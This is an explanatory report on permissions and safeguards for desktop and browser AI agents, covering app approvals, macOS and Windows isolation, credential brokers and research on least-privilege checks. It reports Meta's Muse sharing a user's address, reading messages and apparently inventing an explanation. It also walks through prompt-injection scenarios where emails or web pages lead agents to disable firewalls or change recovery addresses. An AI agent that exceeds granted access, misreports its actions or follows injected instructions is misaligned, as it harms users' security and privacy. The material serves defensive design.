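| What depends on the model? | The agent may ask before sensitive or disruptive actions | Claude is trained to avoid risky operations and to flag signs of prompt injection |

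Both companies have changed their products since they wrote some of these rules. OpenAI's agent at first worked only on Macs, but Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reported its arrival on Windows in late May 2026. A bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Windows Computer Use fails at initialization with EPERM lstat*, describes the same choice between "Allow" and "Always allow" on Windows. OpenAI has also merged Codex into the ChatGPT app. Its newer page for that app still describes the choice of apps and the list of always-allowed ones, but does not repeat the bans on terminals, administrator logins and security prompts, so it is unclear whether all these bans still apply.

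Trading apps are view-only according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, but blocked by default according to its guide to Cowork. The products may differ, or one page may be out of date. Claude should not be able to place a trade in either case, but a view-only app can still reveal a user's balance.

Anthropic is unusually clear about which of its safeguards are hard limits. Its software automatically denies any request for an app on the user's blocklist. Claude is only "trained to avoid" stock trading, entering sensitive data and collecting facial images, and Anthropic warns users not to rely on that training instead of blocking an app. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid modifying or deleting files, which can hardly be a strict rule because much ordinary work involves modifying files. OpenAI writes that its agent "can't" operate a terminal or log in as an administrator, which sounds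 like a hard limit, but the documentation does not describe the mechanism.

OpenAI bans terminals because an agent working in one could bypass the company's security policies. But the agent can also run commands directly, without using the screen, and a separate set of permissions governs that route. The Chinese edition of the company's page on them, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), describes three modes:

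- By default, the agent works within its own workspace and asks before going beyond it or using the internet.
- With "Auto-review", an automatic reviewer answers those requests in the user's place. The boundary of the workspace stays the same.
- With "Full access", the agent can edit any file and run commands with network access, without asking.

These modes matter for settings because programs store many of their settings in files. If a user approves apps one at a time but has turned on full access, the agent can still change many of the same settings by editing files, which is faster than going through the apps. Full access has also caused losses without any attacker. TechFinitive reports that a bug in Codex erased files from Macs, and that OpenAI said the problem affected only computers with full access turned on.

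### Does approving System Settings approve the change?

Suppose a user asks Claude to set a new wallpaper. Claude requests access to System Settings, and the prompt includes the warning "Can change system settings". She approves because that is what she wants Claude to do. System Settings also controls the firewall, the screen lock and file sharing. Anthropic describes reduced control only for browsers, trading platforms, terminals and programming tools, so her approval apparently covers every control in System Settings until the session ends.

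In the agent's software, the approval also covers a later click on the firewall switch. That click can arguably be treated as her decision too, since she had an accurate warning and could have changed the wallpaper herself in a few seconds. Adults often accept broad permissions for convenience, and a company cannot ask about every click.

But the warning doesn't help her decide, because it applies equally to an agent that will change her wallpaper and one that will turn off her firewall. It describes what the application can do, but not what the agent is about to do, which may not be settled yet because the agent chooses its next action after each screenshot. If the agent later visits a web page to find a picture and follows an instruction there to turn off the firewall, she will have approved the application before the agent read that instruction. The firewall change is still unauthorized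 in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

It seems more reasonable to read the user's approval as permission to open System Settings, look around and make the change she asked for. The agent should ask again before making any other change, at least if it weakens a protection or gives someone access. OpenAI similarly advises that agents ask immediately before changing security settings. But the model has to recognize such a change, so the rule is least reliable when something has misled the model about what a switch does.

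The problem is worse because an approval outlasts the task it was given for. If the user next asks, in the same Claude Code session, why her video calls keep dropping, the approval she gave for the wallpaper still applies, and the agent might now plausibly change firewall or VPN settings. With OpenAI's "Always allow", the approval would also cover tasks she has not thought of yet.

Administrator passwords on macOS and consent prompts on Windows can stop an agent from changing some settings, but they don't protect those that a standard user can change freely. They also don't help if the user enters the password herself when a prompt appears partway through a task, which she might well do if she thinks a task such as changing the wallpaper requires it.

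The underlying difficulty is that users approve whole applications, and a single application can include functions with different risks. Apple put wallpaper and firewall settings in one program because people look for settings in one place, although changing the firewall is riskier. Finder, the Mac's file manager, has the same problem. A user who approves it so that Claude can click on the desktop or the Dock also approves a program that, according to Anthropic's warning, "Can read or write any file".

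Approval can also cover less than a whole app. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the documentation for a smaller company's Mac agent, describes how the user approves an app's window and chooses how the agent may help, from reading the window to working with the mouse and keyboard. Read-only approval would be enough for an agent that has to explain a confusing settings page, but not for one that has to change the wallpaper, which requires a click. A single window can still contain several very different switches.

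OpenAI already uses more specific approvals for connectors. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows the app and the proposed action. The user can allow that action once or, for some accounts, also allow future "low-risk actions". Requesting approval for individual actions is easier with a connector because each command has a name, such as "send message". For a click, the software must work out what is under the pointer before it can tell the user what they would be approving.

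Broad approvals can also go wrong through a connected account. *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Meta's agent Muse gave a man's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. Meta attributed this to permissions he had given when he connected his Marketplace profile. Even if he did grant them, a person can agree to let an agent help sell a sofa without agreeing to give a particular stranger their address. No setting changed in this case, but Meta's explanation likewise depends on treating access as permission to act.

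### The dispute over Muse and private messages

In the autumn of 2026, there was also a dispute over what a Muse user had agreed to. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, wrote that the agent had read private messages on his Mac, although he believed he had not turned on Full Disk Access. This macOS permission gives a program access to nearly all of a user's files, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple created it mainly for backup software.

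Meta denied the claim. Its spokesman Andy Stone replied that Muse can read the content of Apple's Messages app only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector (MacDailyNews, *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access*, 2026). Aten also disputed the second condition, writing that he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found the connector enabled (Heer, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, 2026). Heer still found the story confusing because Aten had not described the circumstances clearly.

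In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Manton Reece (2026) describes testing part of Meta's answer on his own computer. He added code to his Mac app that tried to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program that had permission to read it, and macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably cannot read messages without permission. He also thought Muse had made up its first explanation, which was that it had read Aten's notifications.

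His test makes it likely that Full Disk Access was on, whether or not Aten knew it, but it cannot show how that access came to be on or why the connector was enabled. macOS enforces the Full Disk Access setting, and no instruction to Muse can override it. Meta's own software enforces the connector setting, so once a user has granted Full Disk Access, macOS does nothing to keep the agent out of the messages. Turning off only the connector therefore keeps the messages private only if Meta's software works as it should, though a user who sees two switches may reasonably think that either one is enough.

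In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai objects that users have no log or other way to see what a program did with Full Disk Access. He also objects that the permission is all or nothing. His spam filter needs access to the user's mail, but he has to request access to their messages and browsing history too.

### Apple's change to Full Disk Access

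On October 2, 2026, days after Aten's complaint, Apple announced that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action". It wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that put people at risk without their full understanding, and that the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. The announcement named no company and gave no date for the change. A month later, according to EconoTimes, Apple added a general warning to its annual report that agents might exceed the access granted to them and do things that users cannot easily undo.

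*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes a new procedure for granting this access, which appeared on November 16 in the system's second beta, or test version. When a user adds a program to the list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which gives access only to the folders the user selects. A user who clicks the other button, "Bypass System Protections", must confirm each type of exposed data separately with a red button, then turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm once more. A red stop sign then stays next to the program in the settings.

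This is better than a single switch, mainly because of the default. A person in a hurry who takes the first option now gives an agent access to a few folders instead of everything. Requiring the password should also stop an agent that doesn't have it from granting itself access. The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, had worried that Apple would go too far, but he thought the design gave users more control over their Macs.

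The number of clicks is less clearly a benefit. Programs cannot request specific folders from macOS or check which ones they were given, so each developer has to write instructions that lead the user through System Settings and all the confirmations. The user may then follow instructions from the developer whose program would get the access, just when Apple wants her to think independently. If users are unsure which folders to choose, Apple advises them to contact the developer.

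Programs, including agents, that have Full Disk Access in October will keep it after the update unless the user takes it away. Apple will also let developers of backup and assistive software apply to keep the earlier, simpler procedure for new users.

Tsai would have liked a read-only option. It would do little for privacy, since a program that can read a message can leak it, but it would do much more for settings, because a program that can't write to a configuration file can't weaken the settings in it.

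The same beta also changes the permission for screen control, Device Control and Data Access. According to Apple's support page, when a program asks to control the Mac, the user may be able to choose specific protected folders or apps instead. This may mean that macOS itself will limit where an agent can click, in which case users would no longer depend on the agent's maker to enforce app approvals. It may also mean only that the user chooses which folders' or apps' data the agent can read. In either case, a user who allows System Settings so that an agent can change the wallpaper would still be letting it reach the firewall.

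### How macOS protects its record of permissions

macOS stores the user's answers to permission prompts in a database belonging to Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC), the part of the system that manages privacy permissions. A program that could edit this database could give itself permissions without prompting the user.

macOS 27 moved the user's database to a protected location. An observer whom Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes calls this a great move, because an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer alter the user's privacy settings. Before the move, that one permission could lead to others. An agent with access to all of a user's files could have been misled into changing the record of what it was allowed to do.

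The protection depends on System Integrity Protection (SIP), which stops programs from changing the core parts of macOS, even if they have administrator rights. One of Tsai's readers notes that with SIP off, programs can still write to the database in its new place and to the separate system-wide database. Few people turn SIP off by choice, but Tsai, who supports his own customers, reports that the permission lists sometimes stop working and that some users have to turn SIP off to repair them. The database is exposed during the repair, and afterwards the users have to grant all their permissions again in one long series of approvals.

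macOS 27 also began to protect the data folders of certain applications that Apple had not protected before. It does so from a fixed list, and the user who discovered it found Firefox protected but not MacPass, a password manager. An agent with broad access to files may therefore meet a hard limit at one program's data and none at the next, with nothing on the screen to show the difference.

None of this covers the approvals that agents' makers add. OpenAI's list of always-allowed apps is in OpenAI's own settings, so the list's safety depends on OpenAI's software and on the ban on the agent operating that software through the screen.

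### How many prompts a person will read

Every consent system depends on someone reading the prompt. People who see a prompt many times a day may start to approve it out of habit, which security specialists call approval fatigue. Zenity Labs had this concern about the confirmations Perplexity added, and it also applies to 1Password's.

Frequent approval requests can irritate users. TechFinitive's reviewer, Barry Collins, turned on "any app" but left the other permissions at their default. ChatGPT still asked before it wrote or edited files or opened apps, to what he calls "an almost irritating level". He thought the requests removed much of the convenience of automation, but he also found them reassuring, and decided to keep them and turn "any app" off after each job. This is one person's experience, and a journalist testing a risky feature is probably more alert than someone who uses it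 every morning for a year. His account also doesn't show that irritation leads people to approve requests without reading them.

The experiment with Operator by Liao and colleagues gives an idea of what inattention would cost. The attack success rate was 7.6% with an attentive user and 30.9% with one who approved everything. A real user falls somewhere between. If she approves a share f of requests without reading them, and each of the attacks that depends on her approval needs only one, the expected rate is

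7.6% + f × 23.3%.

A user who reads three in four requests would face a rate of about 13%, and one who reads half of them about 19%. For a user who reads only one in ten, the rate is nearly 29%, and the confirmations have lost most of their value. If an attack needs two approvals and the user reads each request independently, f² replaces f, and the rate for the user who reads half falls to about 13%. But these decisions are not independent, because someone who has just approved one step of a task will often approve the next for the same reason.

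It is hard to keep reading approval requests carefully when almost all of them are harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent asks 30 questions a day and one in 3,000 conceals something harmful. The user meets a harmful request about once in 100 days, along with thousands of others where careful reading makes no difference. If the agent asked only before changes to protections, credentials and grants of access, she might see three questions a week. If the harmful request is still among them, it is now one in about 43. The effect does not depend much on the exact figures, because removing harmless questions makes each remaining one more worth reading.

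Prompts should be rare and specific. A specific prompt would name the change and the request that led to it, for example "Turn off the firewall on all networks, while fixing the printer?" Most people could see from this that something was wrong, even if they knew nothing about prompt injection, but they could not tell from "Allow Claude to use System Settings?" Where possible, ordinary code should also fill in the name of the setting, because if the model writes the description, text that has misled it about the change may mislead the user too.

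If the user is asked to approve only some actions, something has to decide which ones. A fixed rule will miss harmful changes that its author did not foresee, such as a longer delay before a password manager locks. OpenAI's Auto-review leaves the decision to another automated system, which is more flexible but, as OpenAI warns, can make mistakes. A user who is asked about every action will be shown the unforeseen changes too, but may have stopped paying attention to the prompts.

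Apple's macOS 27 no longer asks users whether a program may open another developer's protected app data. It refuses by default, and users who want to allow the access have to find the control in Privacy & Security, according to Crosley in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. Users therefore cannot approve this access out of habit in the middle of a task. But the refusal can look like a missing-file error, so an agent may try another way to finish the job or tell its user that the file does not exist.

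## Keeping accounts and passwords out of the agent's reach

An approval prompt protects the user only if she reads it. An agent can't misuse a file it can't open or a password it can't see, even when nobody is watching. Microsoft gives an agent its own account and desktop on the user's PC, and 1Password signs an agent in to a website without showing it the password.

But the agent still has to work inside an online account to pay a bill or answer an email, and that account has settings too.

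### A separate desktop on the same PC

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts along with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. In November 2025, Microsoft began releasing both to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows.

The feature is off until an administrator of the PC turns on "Experimental agentic features" in Windows Settings. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting then applies to everyone who uses that PC. It allows Windows to create an account for each agent and a place for it to work, called the agent workspace, but does not start an agent.

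The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights, and its programs run in a separate Windows session. Windows opens a session whenever someone logs in, and one PC can hold several at once, as when a second family member logs in without closing the first one's programs. The agent therefore has its own desktop and only a limited view of the user's, and the agent and user can work at the same time. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, someone who shuts down the PC during a task may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC", which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

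The agent's account begins with little access to the user's profile, the folder where Windows keeps her files and much of her programs' data. It can get read and write access to six folders there: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature made all six available, and the only way to withdraw them was to turn it off again. Later preview versions ask for consent by default, and the user can choose one of three options for each agent:

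- "Allow Always" lets the agent into the six folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt the user at each request.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help sorting photos also gives the agent access to her Documents folder, which may contain tax returns or a recovery key saved as a PDF. Even under "Never allow", the agent can still use folders that are open to every account on the PC and apps installed for all users. To keep an app away from agents, an administrator can install it only for specific users.

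This arrangement works well for operating-system settings. Changing firewall settings takes administrator rights, which the agent's account lacks. Many other settings apply to only one account, so an agent that changed them would change only its own. The separation can also get in the way of a legitimate request. An agent asked to change the wallpaper would normally change it on its own desktop, where the user won't see it.

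Browsers usually keep their signed-in sessions in a part of the profile outside the six folders, so a browser that the agent opens in its workspace should start signed out of everything, with no unlocked password manager. The agent then lacks most of the delegated authority that made the Comet takeover possible, until the user signs it in to something.

### What Microsoft promises and what it has released

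Microsoft published its principles for agents on the same pages as its features, and they are easy to confuse. The principles are considerably stricter.

| Subject | Principle or goal | What the preview provides |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | An agent never has more rights than the user who started it, including administrator rights | A standard account, with stricter rules promised for later releases |
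| Files | The agent reaches only what the user explicitly permits | Six folders with three consent options, plus folders open to every account |
| Approval | Users approve every request for their data and every action | Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps |
| Records | Windows can check the agent's actions against a tamper-evident audit log | Windows attributes actions to the agent's account |

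The ban on exceeding the user's rights would still let an agent have administrator rights when the user is an administrator, as many people are on their own PCs. A standard account protects better because it lacks those rights even when the user has them.

A tamper-evident log would help an owner find out who turned off a protection, because it would show whether anyone had altered the record. In late 2025 Microsoft called the workspace "auditable" and said that every action in it would carry the agent's identity. An owner could use that identity to tell who acted, as long as the record is intact. Neither the four building blocks Microsoft announced in October 2025 nor its list of what the setting enables includes the tamper-evident log.

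Microsoft says that it built the workspace on recognized security boundaries and will defend them under its normal criteria for security fixes, which is a stronger promise than is usual for an experimental feature. A way for an agent to break out of the workspace should therefore count as a flaw for Microsoft to fix.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presented an early version of Microsoft Execution Containers, a toolkit that lets developers declare the files and network addresses an agent may use. Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. Microsoft made the toolkit generally available in October 2026. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may read the production server's configuration to understand how the site works, but Windows blocks any attempt to change it, even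 if the model selects a change as the quickest way to finish. The agent can't change the policy, so it can't grant itself more access.

Containers limit programs and files more directly than they limit clicks. In the simplest type, the agent's code runs inside the user's own environment with restricted access to files and the network. Microsoft acknowledges that this may be too restrictive for work that needs a desktop. A second type gives the agent a separate session and account, but Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, so an agent that works by clicking may not be able to use it until later.

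The agent workspace does provide a desktop, but its support page still describes it as a preview, and the page's latest dated update is from December 2025. Two tools for employers were also unfinished in October 2026. Microsoft said that Windows would "soon" use Entra, its identity service for organizations, to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported the same timetable for managing the containers centrally through Intune, Microsoft's service for administering a company's devices.

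### Virtual machines and spare computers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own operating system. It separates the agent from the user more thoroughly than a second session does, because the two no longer share one copy of Windows. A program called a hypervisor keeps the two systems apart with the help of the processor.

Microsoft argues that a session is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations and still isolates the agent. That is reasonable for tidying a folder, but for agents that handle sensitive data or run code from outside, Microsoft recommends small, fast-starting virtual machines. It listed these on its roadmap in June 2026, partly because research had shown language models "developing capabilities around escaping sandboxes".

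The other advantage of a virtual machine is that its owner can delete it, along with any weakened protections or false memories the agent left inside, without having to find them first. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available by June 2026, offers organizations disposable machines of this kind as a service. The agent works on a PC in Microsoft's cloud, fully separate from the employee's computer.

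A spare computer offers much the same protection to someone who doesn't want to set up a virtual machine. An old laptop with a fresh operating system contains nothing of value, and the owner can erase it if something goes wrong. It shares no hardware with her main computer, so the agent has no hypervisor to escape from. But it costs money and needs updates, and on a home network the agent may still reach shared drives and other devices.

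The separation is also easy to undo by accident. A folder shared between a virtual machine and the main computer lets the agent reach real files, and whatever it writes there may end up on the user's desktop. Less obviously, if the user signs in to her browser's sync service on the spare laptop, the service may copy her saved passwords there within minutes.

Running an agent on a separate machine does not contain the effects of what it does online. Operator's container kept a changed system setting from affecting the user's computer, but it did not prevent the simulated payment on a site where the user was signed in. Wiping the Mac Mini used in Wang and colleagues' tests would not have reversed the refunds or recalled the leaked messages.

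### How a credential broker works

An agent in a clean workspace has to sign in somewhere before it can do much. If the user types her password into the chat, a copy may remain in the conversation or the agent's memory. A credential broker avoids this by filling in the password for the agent.

1Password first built such a service for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for automated use. 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* says that a person had to approve every login request by default. The version for Claude followed on July 16, 2026. The user manages it from two desktop apps, but it covers Claude's work in the browser, so it is a safeguard for a browser agent.

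The user first connects the two apps. 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature, to make sure that it comes from Anthropic, and asks her to confirm. Each new Claude session then receives its own cryptographic keys, and a login that she approves for one session is invisible to the others. When Claude reaches a login page, the process continues as follows:

1. Claude tells 1Password which website it wants to sign in to and may add a reason. 1Password treats this as an unverified claim and uses it only to look for matching logins.
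2. The 1Password app shows the user which login Claude has requested. She can approve it, choose another or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, she confirms her choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
3. The app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to the 1Password browser extension, which will fill it in only on a website saved with that login.
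4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension enters the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
5. Claude learns that the login succeeded and continues its task in the signed-in account.

Claude can see the title, username and saved websites of each login the user has approved, but never the password or one-time code. The extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory. It deletes them when Claude reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. 1Password also records each approval in the account's usage history.

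*1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) describes the principle as letting an agent use a credential without exposing it. Hostile text can't get a model to reveal a password it never received. A leaked password would still work after the task ended, and on any other site where the user had reused it.

The fingerprint also keeps an agent that controls the whole desktop from approving its own request.

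The service works only on Macs and handles only passwords and one-time codes. 1Password warns that buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work as intended. It also says the service does not yet support passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key that the user normally unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

1Password also acknowledges that an attacker who can run programs under the user's account may be able to interfere with these protections. A desktop agent could give an attacker that access if it runs commands in the user's account and follows a hostile instruction to start a program. Moving the agent to its own account would help, but Microsoft's agent accounts exist only on Windows, so nobody can yet combine them with 1Password for Claude.

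On October 22, 2026, 1Password (2026) extended the idea to other companies' agents with 1Password for Agents. An agent proves its identity with a digital key, and the user approves the login on her own device. At launch, the integrations for Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot were due "over the coming days". The announcement also names Anthropic and OpenAI as partners, but Anthropic's product chief said the sign-in for Claude Duet, an agent for teams, would come "soon". Perplexity, the maker of Comet, is among the further partners.

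1Password doesn't allow standing approvals for Claude, and each new session needs a new prompt. For the platform as a whole, 1Password says only that the frequency of prompts "may vary by integration", so users may see less frequent prompts with other agents.

### An agent in a signed-in mailbox

Suppose both protections did work together. A user asks an agent to find a hotel booking in her webmail. The agent works in its own Windows session, and 1Password signs it in after she touches the fingerprint sensor. One of the emails then misleads the agent into opening the account settings and replacing her recovery address with a stranger's.

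Windows allows a standard account to use a browser, and the user's files and desktop are safe. A policy in Execution Containers would probably not help, because it lists files and network addresses, and the settings page may well have the same address as the inbox. 1Password's role ended when the login succeeded. The mail provider receives a valid request from a signed-in session, so it saves the new recovery address.

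The stranger may now be able to request a password reset and take over the account, even though the old password never leaked. Running the agent in a virtual machine or on a spare laptop would not prevent this.

1Password acknowledges this on its page for the October launch, which says that an agent may "take actions within the signed-in account" and advises people to review the task and the account before they approve access. That advice helps when an agent requests something odd, such as a bank login for a job that involves only email. It can't help much in the mailbox, because searching email for a booking is a good reason to sign in, and the user approves access before the agent has read the message that misleads it.

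Her approval may also last longer than she expects. The nine-hour limit applies to 1Password's copy of the login, but the website's settings determine how long the browser stays signed in, which can be weeks. Claude has no standing access to the vault, as Anthropic says, but it may have something close to standing access to the mailbox unless someone signs out.

The two measures still reduce the damage. An agent signed in only to a mailbox can't directly access the user's bank account, although the mailbox may receive the bank's password reset messages. The attacker also doesn't get a password to try elsewhere and can't get into the rest of the vault.

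A broker could handle more than passwords. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of Android that hides private data from agents. Before the agent reads a page or file, the system replaces data such as a home address or card number with a label that gives only the type of data. When the agent needs the real value, a trusted part of the system checks the rules, asks the user if necessary and fills it in. The system also tracks the data as it moves between apps, so a prompt can show the user where the data comes from, where it would go and what would happen as a result.

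The OpenClaw agent completed an average of 54.44% of 30 phone tasks on ordinary Android and 75.56% on the modified system. Hiding data evidently does not have to make an agent useless, though the gain probably came from the easier interfaces that Zhao and colleagues also gave it.

The system's privacy rules can require consent for an action that changes something if it involves private data. This might catch an agent that sends the user's home address to a shop. It would catch a change to the mailbox's recovery address less reliably, because the new address is the attacker's, not the user's private data. Turning off a second login step might involve no private data. The system would need to recognize these actions as sensitive in themselves, as it does purchases, which always require confirmation.

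### Asking for proof again before the change

The mail provider can stop the change in the mailbox more directly, because it stores the setting. It can require the user to prove her identity again immediately before it accepts a new recovery address, even though she is already signed in. Many websites similarly ask for the current password before setting a new one.

The proof must be something the agent can't obtain. In the Comet case, asking for the current account password did not stop the takeover because the extension filled it in. The newer broker could have a similar problem. 1Password's documentation says that each new request triggers a prompt, but also that an approved login remains available until the session ends, so it is unclear whether filling in the same password a second time would need a second approval.

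One-time codes do little more than passwords to keep an agent out of an account. 1Password for Claude fills in those too, if the user has stored them in her vault and approved the login. If a code is sent by email, an agent working in that mailbox could read it.

A fingerprint or face scan on the user's own device, for example through a passkey, would be much stronger. 1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys, which is inconvenient at the login page but would be useful here, because the agent would have to stop and get the user. If 1Password adds passkey support later, it could keep this benefit by requiring a new scan each time.

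Like any approval prompt, the request has to name the change, in this case the new recovery address, and each confirmation should cover only one change. If a website accepts further changes for an hour after a confirmation, a user who confirms a legitimate new phone number also allows the agent to change the recovery address without another confirmation.

Such a check would take little time in ordinary use. Someone who makes six changes a year to passwords, recovery details, connected apps and forwarding rules would spend one minute a year confirming them, at ten seconds each.

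Confirming each change is more of a burden when changing settings is the task itself. Apple's planned feature for replacing weak passwords is meant to run in the background, and it would be much less appealing if the owner had to give a fingerprint for each of twenty websites. The Passwords app could ask for one confirmation that names all twenty accounts, but the websites would have to trust it. If a change can wait, a website might instead notify the owner and delay the change for a few days so that she can cancel it. The notice would have to go to her phone or to the old recovery address, since an agent with access to her mailbox could delete an email.

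Only a website can add these checks, so users of a site that asks only for a password get no added protection. Website owners have their own reason to add them, because the same checks stop a thief who picks up an unlocked laptop. The checks also don't need to detect whether a person or an agent is clicking.

Where a service allows several users, the owner can also give the agent its own login with fewer rights. Cohen and Culea describe a business owner who has Claude sign in to Stripe with the owner's credentials and summarize the revenue. A view-only login would be enough for that task and would not let Claude change the owner's password or payout settings. The service's records would also show which actions the agent took. Personal mailboxes and shopping accounts rarely offer limited logins, so individuals, who are the least likely to have an IT department, often have to give an agent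 full access to their accounts.

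## Limiting the agent to its task: policies, fixed plans and action checks

A separate account and a credential broker limit which files, passwords and websites an agent can reach, but they do not protect the recovery address of a mailbox that the agent has to open for its task. Protecting that setting requires software that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. Researchers have built several prototypes, and with most of them, agents complete fewer tasks than they do without protection.

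### Why a click is hard to check

A phone app must request the user's location from the operating system, and the request identifies which permission to check. A click involves no such request. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain that the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that spot.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a gap between rules that are too low-level to be robust and rules that are too high-level to enforce. A rule about where on the screen the agent may click would fail as soon as a window moved. A rule such as "never turn off a protection" expresses what the user wants, but the software enforcing it has to know which click would do that. For browser agents, ceLLMate closes this gap by checking the messages that the browser sends to websites, which show more clearly than a click what is about to change.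 Foerster and colleagues point out that desktop programs have no equivalent layer where software could intercept every action.

To enforce least privilege, a safeguard has to determine both what each click would do and which changes the task needs. It can get either wrong, and the second is hard to determine when the user has described the task in a single vague sentence.

### Permissions predicted from the request

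Companies often give an agent every permission that an employee in the same role might need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a narrower approach. A small language model reads the request before the agent starts and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent never receives the others, so nobody can trick it into misusing them.

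Noyan trained the model on 500 synthetic requests and tested it on 100 more, all from six departments of an invented company. Each request had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. To measure the reduction in risk, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3, for a total of 31. A fixed list of permissions for each department removed 27.9% of that total on average. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

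That measure also goes up when the system removes permissions the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the test, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary (a precision of at least 0.90). No version of the model met both conditions.

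Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the list of permissions. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, and it covers harmless records as well as sensitive ones. Even a perfect model could not use that permission to grant access to only the harmless records. A permission called "change system settings" would have the same weakness as approving the whole System Settings app.

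A hostile web page cannot influence the prediction, because the model makes it before the agent opens anything. An attacker could still influence it through the request, for example if the user pasted in text from a stranger's email. Noyan did not test such requests. The evaluation used only written requests and tools with defined functions, without a working agent or a screen.

*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which agents had to choose permissions themselves in a purpose-built web app. There was no attacker, and the researchers varied only how the page presented the choices. When the page highlighted and preselected the broadest option, three agents still completed 98% to 100% of the tasks that involved a single permission, but they chose the narrowest sufficient permission in only 12% to 40% of cases. A user who checked only whether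 the task was done would not have noticed the overly broad permissions.

The researchers then added a verifier that derived a fixed policy from the user's request and checked the agent's choice against it. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the share of tasks completed with the right permission rose from 26% to 70% on the biased page. But on a neutral page it fell from 82% to 72%, and with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B it fell from 72% to 38%. A policy that a weak model derives from the request can therefore worsen the agent's choices on a neutral page. In another version, which worked better, the verifier read the options as text, without seeing the page's design, and both the agent and the verifier reconsidered when they disagreed. On the biased page, the agents then chose the right permission in 96% to 100% of cases and still completed nearly every task.

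If the first estimate is too narrow, the agent needs a way to get more authority during the task. By then it may have read hostile text, so the request for more could come from an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting the agent acquire extra authority for a limited time, drawn from a budget. The owner sets an outer limit, and some combinations are forbidden altogether, such as reading untrusted content, having access to sensitive data and being able to change or send something, all together. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

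The cost of extra authority rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of three elements. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination the agent already has, so it is 1.5 with one element and 3 with two. The system always refuses the third. This would limit the damage from a misled agent, but it would also block much ordinary work. An agent that tidies a mailbox, for example, needs all three elements, because it reads strangers' messages, sees private data and changes things.

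### Policies tied to an app and its current state

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should authorize each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad trust at the start. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, an access-control system that works this way and is designed for computer-use agents that use commands, defined tools or a screen.

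To interpret a click, CSAgent finds the element at the click's coordinates in the list of buttons, switches and other elements that the app exposes to the operating system. It then looks up what that element does. The developers compile this information beforehand, with the help of a language model that reads the app's source code and finds the code that runs when someone presses each element.

Each function has separate rules for the different reasons a user might want it. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file because the user asked to remove a particular one, the request must name that file, and the file must not be critical to the system. If the user asked for a clean-up, the file must be old and in a temporary folder. Before the agent deletes many duplicates at once, there must be a recent backup. CSAgent could therefore block a deletion it had previously allowed because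 the backup is now out of date.

While the agent works, a language model identifies the purpose of the user's request, and ordinary code checks the rules. Text on a web page cannot change the rules or the stated purpose. When an action breaks a rule, CSAgent can prompt the user or send the agent an explanation of the problem so the agent can try something else. Some functions, such as resetting the whole system, always require the user's approval.

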